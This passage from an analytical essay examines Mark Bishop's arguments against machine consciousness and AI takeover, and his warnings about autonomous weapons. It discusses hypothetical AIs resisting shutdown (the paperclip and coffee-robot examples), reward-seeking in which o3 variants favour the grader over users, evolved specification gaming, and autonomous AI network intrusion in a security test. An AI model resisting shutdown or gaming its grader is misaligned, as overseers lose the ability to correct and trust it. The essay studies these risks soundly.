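Bishop's deeper reply is that every computer needs a mapping too. For example, an electronic component might output 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the component computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same component computes OR. Which function it computes depends on a convention, but whether someone is in pain doesn't, so pain can't consist in computing.

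But engineers settle only once what 5 volts means in a computer, and the same convention then works for any program and any input. The rock needs a new table for every run, and the table can't be used to predict what a program will do, because you have to work that out before you can write the table. Bishop grants that the more complex a system is, the fewer consistent readings it allows. These differences are a good reason to doubt that a computer and a rock are on a par, though I would not say they settle what makes one mapping genuine and another a trick.

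### Is panpsychism absurd?

Bishop says little in defence of step 3. In 2004, 2009 and 2021 he gives the same brief reason, that panpsychism seems implausible given how much science knows about the physical world. Chalmers, by contrast, describes himself as agnostic about panpsychism and has explored it at length. Bishop is not a panpsychist. SelfAwarePatterns' *Panpsychism and definitions of "consciousness"* (2016) described him as one on the basis of a video, but he explained in the comments that he meant panpsychism as an absurd consequence.

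Still, accepting panpsychism doesn't make step 2 much easier to accept. Panpsychists typically think the basic constituents of matter have some very simple form of experience, and many deny that a rock as a whole feels anything. In Bishop's version, a rock sees a rose, enjoys a joke and has toothache all at once, because a mapping exists for each experience. Most panpsychists would find that as absurd as he does. Step 3 is therefore safer than his brief defence suggests, and the argument is more likely to fail at step 2.

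Even if the Dancing with Pixies argument succeeds, it rules out only machines that are conscious purely because of the program they run. Some people object that one could also map a brain's states onto a rock. Bishop answers that this would be a problem only if brains produced experience by computing, which he denies.

Other prominent sceptics about conscious AI have ideas about what brains might be doing instead of computing, and don't need Bishop's argument about the rock. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and argues mainly from the differences between brains and computers. Ned Block, the philosopher from whom Bishop takes the term "phenomenal consciousness", takes seriously the possibility that it depends on the brain's biology and not just on its functions. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi ties consciousness to a system's physical causal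 structure, so an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Tononi agrees with Bishop's conclusion but would reject his reasoning about the two robots, because in Tononi's theory silent neurons still contribute to experience if they could have fired.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is sceptical in another sense. He doubts that anyone can currently tell which AI systems would be conscious, because the serious theories disagree so deeply. He has also argued that every worked-out theory of consciousness has some consequence that seems bizarre. If he is right, showing that computationalism has a bizarre consequence counts against it less than Bishop needs, although the consequence that a rock could feel pain is unusually bizarre.

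### From feeling to understanding

The Dancing with Pixies argument is relevant to understanding only if understanding has to be felt. Bishop uses his example of the joke to suggest that it does, and he also relies on Harnad and Searle. Harnad holds that without feeling we would be robots acting as if we knew things. Searle holds that a mental state must be able, at least in principle, to become conscious, which would mean that a machine that can't be conscious has no mental states.

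In *Consciousness and Creativity*, Bishop extends this argument to art. He thinks that a program can produce new images, but that any creativity in them belongs to the people who made and used the program. He cites the artist Harold Cohen, whose program AARON had a reputation for making art on its own. In a lecture to the AISB, Cohen described the work as a collaboration between person and machine.

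Even if Dancing with Pixies is sound and no program can have the felt side of understanding that Harnad says GPT-4 lacks, a program might still answer questions about a story, explain its answers and correct its mistakes. The argument gives no reason to expect it to do any of this badly.

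## Why he rejects AI takeover but fears autonomous weapons

### The reply to Hawking

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI, once humans developed it, "would take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. He said that humans, who evolve slowly, couldn't compete and would be superseded. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, published in *New Scientist*, Bishop (2014) replied that Hawking was wrong because computers will never reproduce everything the human mind can do. He thought Hawking was right about the danger, though, because even such limited machines may threaten humanity's future, for instance as autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.

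In 1997 Kevin Warwick, then Bishop's boss at Reading, wrote that robots already had the brain power of an insect. Warwick expected robots with the brain power of a cat to follow, and then machines as intelligent as people, which would take over. Bishop didn't believe this then and still doesn't. In July 2025 he told The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that AI "certainly won't have a mind to decide it wants to rule the world".

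He gives his full argument in his chapter on the singularity, the predicted point at which self-improving AI surpasses humans at every task. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight.
2. So AI will never match some broader aspects of the human mind. Bishop calls this permanent difference the humanity gap.
3. So a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI working alone.
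4. A machine that lacks these things also can't form goals of its own, so it has no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer programs it to.

The claims about teams and goals don't appear in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, which goes straight from the limits of computers to the danger of weapons. Without those claims, the first two steps don't show that we are safe from AI, because a machine could lack something human and still be able to defeat us.

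### What the humanity gap predicts

Bishop thinks the singularity depends on strong AI. If strong AI were possible, he writes, AI systems would design better AI systems on ever faster computers until they exceeded human performance at everything. But such a runaway process needs only machines that are good at designing AI, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

Bishop's three arguments give little reason to think machines would be bad at taking over. The Chinese room argument assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it can't show that a machine will fail at a task. Dancing with Pixies is about whether machines can feel. Only Penrose's argument is about something a program can't do, and at most it shows that each sound program cannot prove some mathematical truths. A machine with that limit could still outdo people at engineering, persuasion or war.

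Yet Bishop does draw conclusions about performance. In 2021 he described the humanity gap as the difference between a machine's engineered ability to solve problems and the general ability of people. On the podcast he defined artificial general intelligence as performance at least as good as a human's in all intellectual activities, and doubted that any computer would ever achieve it. He also conceded in 2021 that a machine doesn't always need deep understanding to do a particular job. He thinks understanding matters when people treat machines as agents or deal with them in open-ended ways, which is a reasonable hypothesis but needs evidence.

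He relies partly on the history of AI, which he says is littered with breakthroughs that later disappointed. He borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison with a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree but will never reach it that way. In July 2025 he applied this to the huge data centres that technology companies were building, and called the energy they would use in pursuit of general AI "obscene". In 2021 he quoted a source close to Waymo, the driverless car company, who had said in 2018 that the unusual situations a car must handle were "endless". Such situations still cause trouble, but Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

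Bishop concluded in 2021 that general AI "remains as far away as ever". That is hard to maintain in late 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both broke into the network unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

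Neither result amounts to general AI. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of those tasks and did much worse at some kinds of work than at others. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and left the network undefended, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. But breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, and the attacker must find out what is there and change plans when something doesn't work. This is close to the open-ended activity in which Bishop expected a lack of understanding to matter.

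The OpenAI figures also bear on a remark that Bishop quotes from François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Chollet said in 2017 that if AI were going to improve itself recursively, it would already be doing so. AI agents now do some of the work of AI research, so his remark is no longer strong evidence against the runaway that Hawking feared. It remains uncertain whether this work will produce such a runaway, since research can also get harder as it advances.

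### Would a human always improve the team?

The claim about teams sounds almost trivially true. If a person can do something an AI can't, the two together should be able to do more than the AI alone. At worst, the person could leave everything to the AI, and the team would do just as well.

To do better than the AI alone, though, the person has to know when to step in. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right. Its human partner corrects five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it in eight of the cases it got right. Together they get 87 right, which is worse than the AI alone, even though the person contributed something the AI lacked.

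Chess once seemed to support Bishop. In 2005 two amateurs working with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually has little to add.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This is a problem for Bishop, whose claim is about future AI that will be better than people at more and more tasks.

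For example, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

These studies used older models, and many participants had little practice working with AI. Better training might turn losses into gains. Some partnerships have also succeeded, such as Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. So the evidence contradicts the idea that adding a person always helps, but it doesn't show that people have nothing to add.

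Even if Bishop were right about teams, that wouldn't rule out an AI takeover, because his comparison only applies if the AI is willing to be on the human's team. An AI acting against people would face humans and any other AI systems they could trust, and the outcome would depend on how capable and numerous each side was. Teams are also slower and more expensive than an AI working alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the institute's network had a median cost of $168, which would not buy much of a human expert's time.

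### Goals without a mind

Bishop's other reason for dismissing takeover is that a computer has no desires. He asks on what basis a robot that can't formulate its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind. This is a good answer to films in which machines come to hate their makers or crave power, because a program's cleverness is no reason to assume it will have a human conqueror's ambitions.

But the usual case for AI risk doesn't rely on hatred or ambition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a highly capable AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, and they use resources that could become paperclips, so the AI has reason to disempower them, although nobody gave it that goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a more everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch the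 coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has reason to stop them.

Here "goal" and "reason" need not refer to anything felt. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that it selects moves that lead there, though it wants nothing. Russell argues that if you read a program's code and found that it would carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that it is also conscious wouldn't change your prediction. One can doubt that real systems will pursue any single goal so relentlessly, or be competent enough to succeed, but those doubts don't depend on whether the systems have minds.

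Bishop replies that such goals belong only to the designer. He explained this most fully to Pondering AI in 2023, with a story from his early days at Reading. A fellow student had built a six-legged robot controlled by a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a program and keeps those that score well on a measure called the fitness function. The robot waddled for half an hour and then began to walk. The student said that it had learned to walk for itself. Bishop looked at the fitness function and saw that the robot was bound to walk sooner or later, because walking scored well. The robot, like clockwork, hadn't decided anything.

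He is right that the robot's behaviour followed from the fitness function, but that is why a badly chosen fitness function is dangerous. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how the computer artist Karl Sims used a similar method to evolve fast-moving simulated creatures, hoping for clever ways of walking or slithering. Some of the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed on the way down. Sims didn't want this result, though it was as inevitable as the six-legged robot's walk.

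So when Bishop describes a robot's apparent goals as a reflection of its designer's "deep rooted longing", he treats what designers want and what they reward as the same thing. The two can differ in modern AI as well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that used rewards but no safety training. They taught each version that the grader, which scores its answers, favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader favored.

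Bishop could answer that people built the grader too, so the model still has no purpose of its own. But this only settles who is to blame. A system that competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend is just as dangerous to the people it affects if that goal came from a mistake in training.

### Artificial stupidity and weapons

Bishop's own warning is about "artificial stupidity", by which he means the failures of machines that act without understanding. He thinks these failures are most dangerous when the machines are armed. He served as an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. In May 2014 its members went to Geneva for the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons.

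He doubts that current or foreseeable machines can reliably meet three duties under the laws of war: telling combatants from civilians, judging what response is proportionate in a complex situation, and deciding when force is necessary. He illustrates the first duty by quoting a scenario from *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise her fear, see that the children were only playing, and hold fire. A machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

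According to the report, a system without emotions can't use its own feelings to work out what others feel. That may be true, but there are other ways to predict behaviour, and a language model given this story in words could easily explain why the mother is shouting. It is harder to recognise the scene through a camera in bad light, when an enemy may be trying to deceive the machine. The toy turtle that a classifier took for a rifle is stronger evidence for Bishop here than in the debate about understanding, because a weapon that makes that mistake could kill someone, whatever the mistake reveals about minds.

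A fair test would also compare machines with real soldiers, who are sometimes tired, terrified or vengeful. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because a robot needn't shoot first to protect itself. Bishop's doubts about the technology could therefore weaken as it improves.

His second concern is escalation, when autonomous systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. His light-hearted example is *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs pushed it up to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon, plus $3.99 for shipping. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out how. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first one's, perhaps because the seller had no copy and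 planned to buy the rival's if an order came in. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

so that it rose tenfold about every ten rounds. Each rule was harmless by itself. Any person who looked at the price would have known that something was wrong, but neither program had a rule for that.

Bishop's serious example is the border between North and South Korea. In July 2010 the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* reported that South Korea had installed robots with machine guns there. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said the robots would never fall asleep or fear the enemy. Bishop imagines North Korea deploying its own robots, so that two robot armies face each other and a minor incursion escalates into a nuclear confrontation.

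The example is weaker than Bishop suggests when he presents the robots as proof that current AI poses an "existential threat". According to the article he quotes, people in a nearby command centre operated the robots remotely, so the decision to fire was not automated. The robots make an accidental border clash easier to imagine, but such a clash would be far from ending humanity. Escalation to nuclear war would require many further decisions, presumably by people.

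His concern about autonomous weapons has nevertheless become much more mainstream. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes growing alarm over their use in wars, including those in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. The Red Cross, the pope and the head of the UN all want binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules at a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks work by consensus among 128 states, so a few objectors can block an agreement. They ended on 21 November, twelve years after the first meeting, with no treaty but a promise to develop rules within two years. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), those rules could be legally binding or optional.

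Bishop also worries about other harms that, like those from autonomous weapons, come from what people do with machines that understand nothing. In 2023 he told Pondering AI that hostile states could use language models to produce thousands of believable web pages and link them together, which would push false claims, such as ones about vaccines, up Google's rankings. He also expected AI to make the rich richer without making the poor any better off.

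### Whether the warning undercuts the dismissal

Bishop thinks the two robot armies in his Korean scenario could cause a catastrophe without wanting a war, just as the two pricing programs made a book expensive without wanting to. But if machines can cause a catastrophe without understanding, feeling or wanting anything, their lack of a mind can't be what protects us from a takeover.

Bishop might say that a takeover is different because subjugating people means intending to rule them. If he denies only that a computer could form such an intention, his two positions are consistent. But Hawking predicted that humans "couldn't compete" and would be superseded, which could happen without any machine intending it. Bishop would then have answered a narrower worry than Hawking's.

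A better way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish blunders from sustained competence. A weapon can do terrible damage in seconds by misreading a scene, whereas taking control from humanity would probably require a long series of successful actions against people trying to prevent it. If machines without understanding always broke down over long, unfamiliar tasks, autonomous weapons could be a grave danger while a takeover remained impossible. This view is coherent and was a reasonable bet in 2014. But it relies on the prediction about performance that Bishop's philosophical arguments can't support, and the results from 2026 make that prediction less likely to be right.

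The distinction also affects how well Bishop's advice to keep humans in the loop works. It is good advice for blunders, since anyone can see that a book about flies isn't worth $23 million. It is less reliable when a system's work is too complex for its supervisors to check, or when the system has learned to satisfy its grader against their interests. In both cases, people may also have reasons not to supervise. The booksellers left their programs alone because watching every price would have cost more than it was worth, and an army whose opponent's weapons react in milliseconds has a much stronger reason to leave its own weapons unsupervised.
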